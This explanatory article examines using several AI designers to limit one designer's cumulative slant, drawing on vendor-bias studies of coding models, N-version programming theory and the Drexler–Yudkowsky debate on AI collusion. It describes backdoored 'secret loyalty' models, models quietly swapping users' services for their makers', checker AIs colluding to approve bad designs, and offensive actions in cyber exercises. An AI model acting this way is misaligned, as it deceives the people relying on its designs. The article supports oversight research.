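# Using several independent AI designers to limit the influence of any one

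## Why one designer's influence adds up, and what several designers are meant to do

Using several independent AI designers is a proposed safeguard for organisations that hand much of their design work to AI. An AI designer is an AI system that produces designs (code, circuits, plans) which people approve and then build. The worry is that one such system, working on thousands of jobs, could shape what people build through small decisions that nobody examines closely. To limit that influence, an organisation could give two designers the same job, split a large job between them, keep a second supplier ready, or make sure that one maker's part can be replaced with another's.

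AI designers already exist. The AI company Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the software the company runs, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### A utility and its 200 changes

In a hypothetical case, a water utility uses one AI designer to rebuild its control software, the programs that read sensors, open valves and start pumps. The designer delivers 200 separate changes over two years. Each change has to meet acceptance criteria, which are the tests and requirements a design must satisfy before approval. For example, the pump must start within two seconds of the command, the tank must not overflow in simulation, and the old alarms must still sound. All 200 changes pass, and an engineer signs off on each one.

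The acceptance criteria always leave some design decisions open, so that several options would pass. These decisions are free choices. Change 12 needs a service to carry messages between pumping stations, and three cloud companies sell one that would pass. Change 31 must handle a sensor going silent, and either holding the last reading or falling back to a fixed value would pass the tests. Change 58 must store old readings, but the criteria don't specify a format. A designer with a systematic tendency to settle free choices one way has a slant, whether or not anyone intended it. Cumulative influence is the combined effect of one designer's free choices across many individually approved designs. By change 200, the utility may find that its messages, archives and alarms all run on one company's services, though nobody there decided that they should, and that leaving would mean rebuilding half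 the system.

Some of this drift is good engineering. Once a designer has picked a company's message service in change 12, picking the same company's storage in change 58 makes sense, because the two already work together. Early choices therefore affect the design more than late ones, and a slant that is fairly weak at each step can still have a large effect overall.

Reviewing designs one at a time can miss a slant that shows up clearly across many of them. Suppose a utility's designer makes 200 changes, each settling three free choices, and every choice has two acceptable options, one of which ties the utility to company A. An even-handed designer would pick A half the time, but this one picks it 60% of the time. All three choices go to A in about 22% of the slanted designer's changes (0.6³) and 12.5% of an even-handed designer's (0.5³), so three A's in a single change are only weak evidence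 of a slant. Over all 600 choices, an even-handed designer would pick A about 300 times, with a standard deviation of about 12 (the square root of 600 × 0.5 × 0.5), while the slanted designer would pick it about 360 times. That is almost five standard deviations higher, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tries.

This is a toy model. It treats the choices as unrelated, although change 12 shows that they are related, and it assumes that someone knows the even-handed rate is 50%. In practice nobody knows that rate, and A's product may really be the better one 60% of the time. An auditor could count all 600 choices without a second designer, but would need something to compare the count with, and another designer's record on the same jobs is one of the few usable comparisons. Real reviewers may also see less than the utility's engineers do. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*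 (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often have little view of an AI system's intermediate steps and do not always verify its code before accepting it.

### Where a slant comes from

The most ordinary source of slant is habit. A language model learns to program from existing code and tends to reproduce what is common there. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) tested eight widely used models and found that they defaulted to Python and used popular data-science libraries in tasks that did not need them. Such a slant can shape what the utility ends up with even if nobody in particular gains from it.

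The developer's commercial interest is another source of slant. Several companies that make models also sell cloud services, and Catal and colleagues found that six of ten models with such ties chose the affiliated company's services significantly more often than unaffiliated models did. This shows that the slant follows the affiliation, but not that anyone trained for it. A company's model may simply have seen more of that company's documentation, so habit and commercial interest can be hard to tell apart from outside. An earlier study, *The Invisible Hand* (2025), found that models can also replace a service already present in a user's code with one from a provider they favour. At the utility, a repair to one pumping station could quietly change its supplier.

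A slant could also come from goals, either the model's own or those of someone who tampered with it. The evidence for this is thinner and more mixed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models deliberately built with a "secret loyalty", which covertly advance one party's interests while appearing to work normally. Such tampering is therefore possible in principle, but whether any commercial product contains such a model is a separate question.

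Much of the available evidence on unintended goals that arise in training comes from developers assessing their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had "dangerous coherent goals" that would raise the risk of sabotage, by which it meant a model using its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. It reached a similar judgement in April about the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, called it "very unlikely" that the models covered had severe, pervasive misalignment that the company had failed to notice, and rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. The company's overall risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings nonetheless rose from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk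 Report* (2026) noted. The outside check was modest, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own document and described their review as relatively lightweight.

In one well-documented set of incidents, AI misbehaviour looked more like excess zeal than a hidden agenda. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed cases in which Claude models took offensive actions on the real internet during cybersecurity exercises. One model kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. The company called the actions misaligned but found that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises". This is some reassurance about secret aims but not much about slant, because a model with no dangerous goals can still be biased in the same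 direction across 600 free choices.

### An older version of the idea

Engineers tried using several designers to catch errors long before AI could write code. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification without talking to each other, ideally with different algorithms and programming languages. The specification fixes what the program must do, the format of its data and the points at which the versions' results will be compared. A supervising program gives every version the same input, compares the results and takes the majority output. If two versions out of three command a valve to close and the third commands it to open, the valve closes. Railway switching and airliner flight control have both used the method. It depends on the conjecture that separate teams will rarely make the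 same mistake, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested experimentally in 1986, with discouraging results.

The method is harder to apply to slant. A vote can expose an error, such as a program confusing litres with gallons, because there is a right answer to compare it with. A free choice, by definition, has no wrong answer. Many free choices also never reach the vote, because three versions can send the valve identical commands while all storing their records with company A. Catching errors and limiting slant are therefore separate aims, and a measure can do one well while barely doing the other.

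### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for using several AI designers to limit the influence of any one needs four things to be true.

1. Several AI designers capable of the work are available.
2. Their slants differ.
3. People can compare the designers' work, or keep it apart.
4. People can replace any one designer, or the part it made, without rebuilding the rest.

If all four premises hold, a single designer's slant either shows up in comparison with the others' work, stays confined to one part of the system, or lasts only until someone replaces that part. The measures depend on these premises to different degrees.

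| Measure | What people do | Premises it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Give the same design task to several designers and compare the results | 1, 2, and the "compare" half of 3 |
| Partitioning | Divide one system into parts and give each part to a different designer | 1, 2, and the "keep apart" half of 3 |
| Dual sourcing | Keep two suppliers able to provide the same component | 1 and 4; also 2, if the aim is to limit slant |
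| Interchangeability | Design components so that another maker's can take their place without changes elsewhere | Brings about 4, but needs 1 to be of use; also 2, if the aim is to limit slant |

At the utility, duplication would mean having two designers each write change 12. If one picks company A's message service and the other picks company B's, the engineers learn that there was a choice to make, which they couldn't tell from the passing tests. Partitioning would give the pumps to one designer and the archives to another. Neither could then slant the whole system, but the engineers would learn nothing about either designer's slant. The two measures conflict somewhat, because comparing designers requires overlapping work, which partitioning removes.

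Dual sourcing and interchangeability keep some of their value even if every designer has the same slant. A utility with a second supplier can still switch if the first doubles its prices or goes bankrupt. But replacing one design with another that has the same slant doesn't reduce the slant, so limiting slant this way depends on the premise that designers' slants differ.

How likely two designers are to share a slant depends on where it came from. They are less likely to share one that comes from commercial interests, since company A and company B each want the utility's business for themselves. Tampering may well affect only one maker's model, unless the tamperer planted something in data that many makers use. Habits are harder to catch, because models that learned from much the same public code may share them. Two designers would then agree on change 12, and comparing their work would not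 reveal the slant.

### Drexler's proposal and its critics

The best-known argument for using AI systems to check each other comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services. One section addresses the fear that several highly capable systems would collude, secretly cooperating to deceive the people relying on them. Drexler returned to this fear in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which describes a division of labour: AI models compete to propose and criticise plans, humans choose with advice from other competing systems, specialised agents carry the plans out, and other systems monitor the work. The essay traces the idea to around 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin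 Minsky urged Drexler to publish it.

Collusion is easier when the actors are few and alike, when they can talk freely, when they deal with each other repeatedly and can see each other's moves, when a conspiracy can succeed without including everyone, and when everyone involved knows all of this. Drexler argues that engineers control most of these conditions and often have practical reasons to choose ones that make collusion harder. They can use many different systems, limit the channels between them, and have fixed models answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. If a single honest critic can expose a bad design, the conspiracy has to include every critic. Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind resist collusion, in response to the view that capable AI systems will collude however people arrange them.

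Some of these conditions help the utility more than others. Wiping a designer's memory between changes makes it harder to strike a bargain with another designer, but a habit built into the model needs no memory to affect all 200 changes. Cutting communication has the same limit, because two designers with the same habit don't need to talk to act alike. Separate parties can also converge on whatever option stands out to all of them, which game theorists call a focal point. Diversity among the systems is the only one of Drexler's conditions that bears on slant.

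Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be lethal by default, rejects the scheme for sufficiently capable systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that if people set twenty superintelligences with different goals against each other, they would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. In one example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs a nanotechnology system, and another that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves it. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it gains by approving, and the two need never exchange a message. Yudkowsky adds that human-level intelligences could not verify such a commitment, so his objection concerns systems beyond that level.

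The two later argued the point directly and came slightly closer to agreeing. Yudkowsky allowed that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate with each other, but asked what anyone could do with them that would stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that such systems could still excel at bounded tasks, including engineering design, and that people could use them to build strong defences first. Most of that dispute is about how much time there will be, so several designers could still be useful on a water utility in the meantime.

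Another objection is that splitting AI into services must fail, because either the services are too limited to matter or one of them is intelligent enough to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. Drexler replied that the argument about collusion never assumed limited intelligence. A more awkward objection to using several AI designers is that they may be copies. Two instances of one model have the same knowledge and little reason to expose each other, and even models from different makers were trained on much of the same text. Drexler largely agrees about copies, and holds that for some purposes people must treat any number of them as a single source of information. A utility that buys designs from two vendors whose products run on the same underlying model would then have only one designer for the purpose of limiting slant.

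## Evidence that an AI model's design choices repeat and accumulate

The water utility is hypothetical, but researchers have measured parts of the same pattern in real models. Catal and colleagues made the most careful measurement, of a model's tendency to favour its own company's services, which they call vertical integration bias.

### Models and their makers' services

The benchmark has 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files, translating text or passing messages between programs. Services from several companies could handle each scenario, which the researchers checked against the companies' documentation. Every scenario contains four small tasks, each in three forms: a plain description, a half-written program with gaps, and a description followed by a list of suitable services. Thirteen models did every version five times, which produced 15,600 programs. Ten of the models have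 ties to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba or the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, have no known tie to any of these and serve as controls.

The bias score compares each affiliated model with the controls:

bias = Σ wₛ (pₛ − cₛ)

Here pₛ is the share of the model's programs in scenario s that use its own company's services, cₛ is the controls' average share for those services, and wₛ weights the scenario by the number of programs. A program that uses two companies' services counts half for each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google services in 47.0% of its programs. The three controls used them in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, or 28.2% on average, so the model's bias is 18.8 percentage points.

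That was the largest bias on these single tasks. Besides the six models that significantly favoured their own company, two had little or no bias and two were significantly biased against their own company. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its programs and Amazon's in only 11.8%. A model's maker is therefore a fairly poor guide to which company's services it favours.

The bias grew when the models worked as agents, using tools to build a project over several steps. Seven affiliated models and the three controls built 2,000 ten-file projects. All seven favoured their own company, by up to 39.2 points, and the bias was significantly larger than on single tasks for six of them. Seeing the whole job at once doesn't seem to explain this. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all ten files in a single reply, 43% of its choices in the main files went to Google, compared with 79% when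 it worked in steps.

### Early choices that carry over

Four of the ten files did jobs that had little to do with the first file's. In the messaging scenario, the first file publishes an event to a message service, and these four summarise results, check text for unsafe content, translate it and store records. A project could easily use Amazon for the messages and Google for the translation. The researchers took the runs in which the first file used a service from the model's own company and measured how much of the work in these four files went to that company too.

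| Model (affiliation) | Bias on single tasks (points) | Bias in agentic work (points) | Persistence into unrelated later files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 | 90.3% |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (Microsoft–OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 | 14.3% (7 runs) |
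| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 (Microsoft–OpenAI) | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 | 58.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 | 77.8% (9 runs) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 | 51.2% |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | not tested | not tested |

In one run of a scenario about searching system logs, Nova Pro and two of the controls, DeepSeek and Grok, all chose Amazon for the main files, which was a sensible choice. Nova Pro then used Amazon for all four later files, while DeepSeek and Grok switched to other companies for all four.

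Some carry-over is just good engineering, so Catal and colleagues looked at the cases where an affiliated model and all three controls had started with the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed with Google for 91.7% of the later work (about 3.7 of the four later files), compared with 45.2% (about 1.8 files) for the controls. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Nova Pro also stayed significantly more than the controls did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. In the strongest case, then, roughly half of the carry-over would also occur with other models.

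The researchers also supplied the first file themselves. Later files used the same provider 78% of the time when it was the model's own company and 50% of the time when it was a rival. So the early choice seems to influence later ones by itself, and the model's preference for its own company adds to the effect. A plan made at the start could have produced the same pattern, so in another test the researchers gave three models one task at a time without showing them the later ones. Persistence was still between 66% and 87%, although Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 95% to 76%.

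This is the closest measured case of cumulative influence, because each file uses a service that can do the job and the slant appears only when someone compares whole projects from different models. It still differs greatly from the utility example. The models wrote ten files in one session rather than 200 changes over two years, and nobody approved the files one by one. The study also didn't measure what it would cost a customer to leave.

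Carry-over also makes a slant harder to detect by counting. The earlier calculation for the utility treated 600 choices as unrelated, which put the slanted designer almost five standard deviations above an even-handed one. Suppose instead that the choices come in groups of five and the first in each group settles the other four, leaving only 120 separate decisions. An even-handed designer's count of choices for company A would then have a standard deviation of about 27 (5 × √(120 × 0.5 × 0.5)) instead of 12, and the same surplus of 60 would be only 2.2 standard deviations. An even-handed designer would produce a surplus at least that large by chance about once in 70 tries.

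### Replacing a service the user chose

Those experiments left the choice of provider open, while *The Invisible Hand* looked mainly at cases where the user had already chosen one. The study began by accident when one of its researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool, and the model rewrote the program to use Google's paid speech recognition.

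The researchers gave seven models code that used a particular service and asked for routine work on it. The models replaced the service with another provider's in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most replacements happened when the model was fixing bugs or translating code into another programming language. The rate was 0.3% when it was adding features or tests. In a separate test, 87% of human participants did not notice the replacement.

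These rates are small, but a utility makes many changes. At 2% per change, it should expect about four replacements in 200 changes, and the chance of none is under 2%. Even at 0.3%, the chance of at least one is about 45%.

The study is weaker evidence of slant, though. The models switched to Google most often, but in only 15% of the replacements. The services they swapped in also didn't match the ones they favoured when writing from scratch. Most of this looks more like sloppy editing than a consistent bias. The models are also old, and newer ones may well make fewer such replacements.

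### Claude Code's favourite tools

Catal and colleagues tested no Claude models, so their results don't cover Anthropic's Claude Code, the most widely used coding agent. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Ong and Vikati opened four new projects and made open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication", without naming any tool. With three Claude models and three runs of each prompt, they collected 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained an identifiable main pick.

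In some categories, Claude Code nearly always made the same pick. It chose GitHub Actions for 94% of the automated build-and-test systems and Stripe for 91% of the payment systems. It chose Vercel to host every JavaScript project and never made Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud its main pick for hosting. Rewording a request left the top pick unchanged about three quarters of the time. The most common choice overall, at 12% of the picks, was to write its own solution instead of using an outside product. Anthropic doesn't own GitHub, Stripe or Vercel, so a preference for its own maker's products can't explain these favourites.

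The favourites also changed from one model version to the next. Prisma and Drizzle are two tools that connect a JavaScript program to its database. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, Opus 4.5 picked it 40% of the time, and Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle instead. Sonnet 4.5 always picked Celery to run background jobs in Python, while neither Opus model ever did. The samples are tiny (the Prisma result comes from 44 picks in one project), but chance is unlikely to explain such large changes.

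Over two years the utility would probably go through several versions of its designer, so one habit might not have time to build up. But it could end up with two sets of tools to maintain, and every other customer of the same designer would get the new version's habit at about the same time.

This study warrants caution. Ong and Vikati work at Amplifying, which runs private benchmarks for companies that sell programming tools. Ong advertises this service in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*. The firm benefits if those companies believe that an AI agent's picks will decide their sales. The researchers also used Claude Code to extract the picks from its own responses.

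Ong suggests that the habits could reinforce themselves. A popular tool appears often in the training data, so agents recommend it, more projects use it, and the next model learns from those projects. Ong says that nobody at the firm has measured the whole loop. Prisma is some evidence against a strong version of it, because it was an established tool and lost its place within a few model releases.

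### How much code comes from AI, and from whose models

A habit matters more if the model that has it writes a lot of code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, carried out between May and July. On average they said that agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, that they wrote 38% with some AI help, and that they wrote 27% entirely by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people answered in ranges.)

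Data from GitHub, a site where many developers store and share code, also suggest that AI coding agents are widely used. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing GitHub's annual report *Octoverse* (2026), says that more than 40% of September's pull requests (proposed changes to a project) began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. JetBrains and GitHub both sell AI coding tools, so they have some interest in reporting high numbers. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an academic study that used older data, estimated that 16% to 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents.

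It is harder to say whose models write this code. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found in the same survey that 39% of developers used Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot, 16% OpenAI's Codex and 12% Cursor. These are shares of developers, not of code, and a tool can use more than one model. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that in October GitHub launched a system for Copilot that picks a model, or a mix of models, for each step of a task.

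Public GitHub data suggests much more concentration. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of identifiable agent work there to Claude Code. That figure almost certainly overstates Claude Code's share, probably by a wide margin, because Claude Code signs its work by default and several rivals don't. Nobody outside the companies seems to know the true share.

Amplifying also checked whether people review what agents write. In a sample of 268 accepted pull requests that agents wrote for established projects, 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, but it suggests that the utility, where an engineer signs off on every change, is an optimistic case.

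### Quality, popularity, habit or aim

A model that keeps choosing the same service may be right to do so. The controls in Catal and colleagues' study address part of this objection. If Google's services were better or better known, the unaffiliated models would choose them as often as Gemini does, and subtracting their rate from Gemini's would leave no difference. The size of the bias depends on the control. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias is 13.3 points against Mistral's model alone and 28.1 against xAI's, and it is positive against every combination of the three control models.

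But the controls may have slants of their own, and any preference that all the models share also cancels out. On single tasks, each control chose IBM in less than 1% of its programs and Alibaba in less than 1%, although the researchers had found suitable services from both companies for most of the scenarios. Those services may be worse or harder to use. If they aren't, the bias score would miss the slant against them completely.

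Market popularity doesn't explain everything either. *The Invisible Hand* cites a report that gave Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft 23%. In the study's cloud-hosting tasks, more than 30% of the programs used Amazon, but only 2% used Microsoft. But market share is a rough stand-in for how often a service appears in public code, and the researchers had no access to the training data.

A model may also write better code for some services than for others, in which case sticking to the ones it handles best would be good engineering. People choose tools for the same reason. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, saying that the team built the product with tools "the model was already fluent in". A model's tendencies can therefore shape a design even when a person makes the choice.

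Human engineers have habits too, and dominant vendors had loyal customers long before AI could program. None of these studies gave the same tasks to people, so it's unclear whether models are more biased than a typical engineer. Scale is a stronger reason to worry about models, because the same bias can affect all of a model's customers, whereas the different habits of a thousand engineers partly cancel out.

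None of the studies shows a model pursuing an aim across designs, and Catal and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of intent. Good evidence of an aim would be a model that gave something up to keep pushing in one direction, or found another route when someone blocked the first. The results look more like a loosely held habit. In agentic work with a list of options, moving a model's own company from last place to first raised that company's share from 30% to 67%. List order should have little effect on a model set on promoting its maker. This matters for the safeguards because a model with an aim might adapt to get around a second supplier or a new rule, while one acting from habit won't.

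## What it means for two designers to be independent

A second AI designer is worth having only if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors or, where the aim is to limit influence, its slant. Engineers usually ask for "independent" designers, but the word can describe either how two designs were made or how they behave. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, recall that theory and experiments disproved some developers' belief that separately written programs would obviously fail independently.

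### Three meanings of independence

Suppose the water utility has two programs monitoring one pump, and either program can stop it. Both programs must fail on the same set of sensor readings for the pump to keep running when it should have stopped.

Separate development means that the designers worked without communicating, so it describes only the process. Managers can keep human teams apart. AI models aren't organized into teams, but as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out, people can instead vary the model, the programming language and the prompt. Separate development is a weak condition, since even two fresh sessions of the same model meet it.

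Two programs are independent on a given input if learning that one fails on it doesn't change the probability that the other does. Suppose the input is a pressure sensor going silent while the pump is starting. Each designer might have written any of many programs, and some of those would fail on this input, so before anyone has seen the two programs, each has some probability of failing.

Failure independence is the same condition applied to an input that nobody knows in advance. If it holds, failure rates multiply, so two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand will both fail on one in a million. Safety engineers want this property because they never know which input will come next.

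*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that developing programs separately does not make their failures independent overall. In the paper's model, keeping the teams apart makes failures independent on each input, which is about the most that separation could achieve. The programs still fail together more often than you would expect from multiplying their overall failure rates.

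### The Eckhardt and Lee model

The model has two random draws. One picks an input x with probability Q(x), which reflects how often that input occurs in use. The other picks a program from all the programs people might have written to the specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. If 30% of the possible programs mishandle a silent sensor, the difficulty of that input is 0.3.

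A single program's probability of failure is the average difficulty, weighted by how often each input occurs:

P(one fails) = Σ Q(x) θ(x) = E[θ]

Now draw two programs separately and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and neither draw affects the other, so the probabilities multiply:

P(both fail on x) = θ(x)²

Nobody knows which input will come, so the next step is to average over all of them:

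P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) θ(x)² = E[θ²]

The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much the quantity varies. Therefore:

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure probabilities would give E[θ]². The variance is added to this. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, since most programs handle most inputs correctly and the failures cluster on a few.

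Two similar coins illustrate the result. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the expected 0.25. The difference arises because the coins share the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

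For programs, the shared condition is the difficulty of the input. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an aircraft's control software, where landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in good weather. Two teams in different countries would still both find the landing harder. An unclear specification can also make an input difficult for every team, since they all read the same document.

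Making the programs better doesn't necessarily make their failures independent. Independence requires all inputs to be equally difficult, and difficulty can be low on average but still vary widely from input to input. If the utility's designers both fix their errors on ordinary readings, they may well both still fail on a small set of awkward inputs.

### A worked example

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs and four possible programs. A team produces program 1 with probability 0.1, program 2 with 0.2, program 3 with 0.4 and program 4 with 0.3. The difficulty of an input is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that fail on it.

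| Input | How often it occurs, Q(x) | Programs that fail | Difficulty, θ(x) | Q(x) θ(x) | Q(x) θ(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| x₃ | 0.004 | 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

One version fails with probability 0.0058, and both fail with probability 0.0037. If the failures were independent, both would fail with probability 0.0058² = 0.0000336, which is about 110 times lower. When one version fails, the other also fails with probability 0.0037 / 0.0058, or about 64%, so adding a second version removes only about a third of the failures. 98.5% of the joint failures come from x₃ and x₄, which together make up less than 1% of the inputs.

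These numbers are deliberately extreme. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a pattern of difficulty they considered more reasonable, in which a single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Five versions with a majority vote then failed roughly 100 times less often than one, whereas they would have failed more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. This pattern was also a guess, because they had no data on how difficulty varies in real software. In both examples the extra versions help, but much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

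The result is also an average over all the pairs that teams might produce. The utility would own only one pair, and the two programs in it could fail on entirely different inputs. Estimating θ(x) directly would require many separately written programs for the same job, which Littlewood and colleagues thought unlikely to be possible in practice.

AI models make it much more feasible to measure how often each input causes a failure. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write 24,800 programs for each of three small programming problems, and found that their failures also overlapped more than they would if the programs failed independently. The utility could likewise run its designer a few hundred times on one change and count the failures on each input. It would still need a reliable way to tell right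 outputs from wrong ones, and the hardest inputs may be ones that nobody thought to test.

### Designers with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from the same population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this model to programs developed using different methods. A method here is the set of constraints people place on the work, such as the programming language or the testing procedure. For AI designers, the choice of AI model would be part of the method.

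Each method has its own difficulty function, θA(x) or θB(x). The two programs are again independent on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θA(x) θB(x). Averaging over the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the two methods are identical, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and then the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

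Suppose half of the utility's difficult inputs are sensor faults and half are power faults. Programs written with method A fail on 1.8% of the sensor faults and 0.2% of the power faults, while programs written with method B fail on 0.2% of the sensor faults and 1.8% of the power faults. Every program therefore fails on 1% of the difficult inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 100 inputs in a million. Two method-A programs both fail on 164 in a million, because both fail mostly on sensor faults. A method-A program and a method-B program both fail on only 36.

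Forced diversity means choosing different methods on purpose, as Airbus did for the A320's flight control software. For two designs to fail together less often than independent ones would, each method has to be strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system, and the one negative correlation they cite comes from an experiment they call rather contrived. Almeida and colleagues have since found some negative correlation when they paired human-written programs with AI-written ones, though only on simple problems.

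Forced diversity can be worthwhile even when the covariance is positive. Because the square of θA − θB is never negative, the probability that a mixed pair fails together is at most the average of the probabilities for two A programs and for two B programs. A utility that can't tell which method is better therefore loses nothing on average by using both.

Two programs from different methods can fail together more often than two programs from the better method. Suppose method A fails on 2% of sensor faults and never on power faults, while method B fails on 3% of sensor faults and half of all power faults. The methods have very different weaknesses. Yet if the two kinds of fault are equally common, two A programs fail together on 200 inputs in a million, while an A and a B fail together on 300, because B is slightly worse than A on sensor faults, the only inputs where A fails. A weak AI model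 is therefore not a good second designer just because it is unusual.

The best mix of design methods also depends on how many versions must be correct. When one is enough, Littlewood and Miller's results favour spreading the versions as evenly as possible across the available methods, other things being equal. With five versions and methods A, B and C, for example, AABBC is better than AAABC. No such simple rule holds under majority voting, when two out of three versions must be correct. Littlewood and colleagues note that three different methods can then do worse than one method used three times.

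In practice, people choose methods knowing little about θA and θB. They may know that programmers make different mistakes in different languages, but the same mistake can cause constant failures in one program and none in another. Even using very different equipment doesn't guarantee independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, considered a reactor with two shutdown systems, one reading temperature and the other pressure, and concluded that engineers still couldn't assume the two would fail independently.

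Testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. The utility could face this trade-off if it held both designers to the same acceptance criteria. The tests would remove the errors they cover from both designs, leaving only errors that the tests don't cover.

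### From failures to free choices

These models are about failures, and none of the papers applies them to choices that aren't errors. Using them for slant is an extension, but the algebra allows it, because the derivation never uses the fact that failing is bad. It needs only an event that either happens or doesn't. So replace "fails on x" with "takes option c at decision x", where c might be buying from company A. If s₁(x) and s₂(x) are the probabilities that two separately run designers take option c at decision x, then:

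P(both take c) = E[s₁] E[s₂] + Cov(s₁, s₂)

The chance that a model makes the most common choice seems to vary between decisions, much as difficulty varies between inputs. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts that each had many valid one-word answers. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, but when asked for a virtue, they gave their most common answer, "honesty", only 23% of the time. If one of these two questions is picked at random, a single answer to it is the most common one 59% of the time. If two separately drawn answers to that question were independent, both would be the most common one 35% of the time, but the true figure is 48%. It is higher because a question with one obvious answer makes every model more likely to give that answer, just as a hard input makes every model more likely to fail.

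Zero covariance is a good result for failures, because the average failure rate is small and its square, the chance of both failing together, is tiny. It is not enough for slant, because a slanted designer may choose the same option most of the time, which makes the average rate high. Two designers can therefore have exactly the same slant even when their choices are statistically independent.

The table below gives two invented pairs of designers. Each designer makes 100 changes to the utility's software, and each change includes one free choice between company A and company B.

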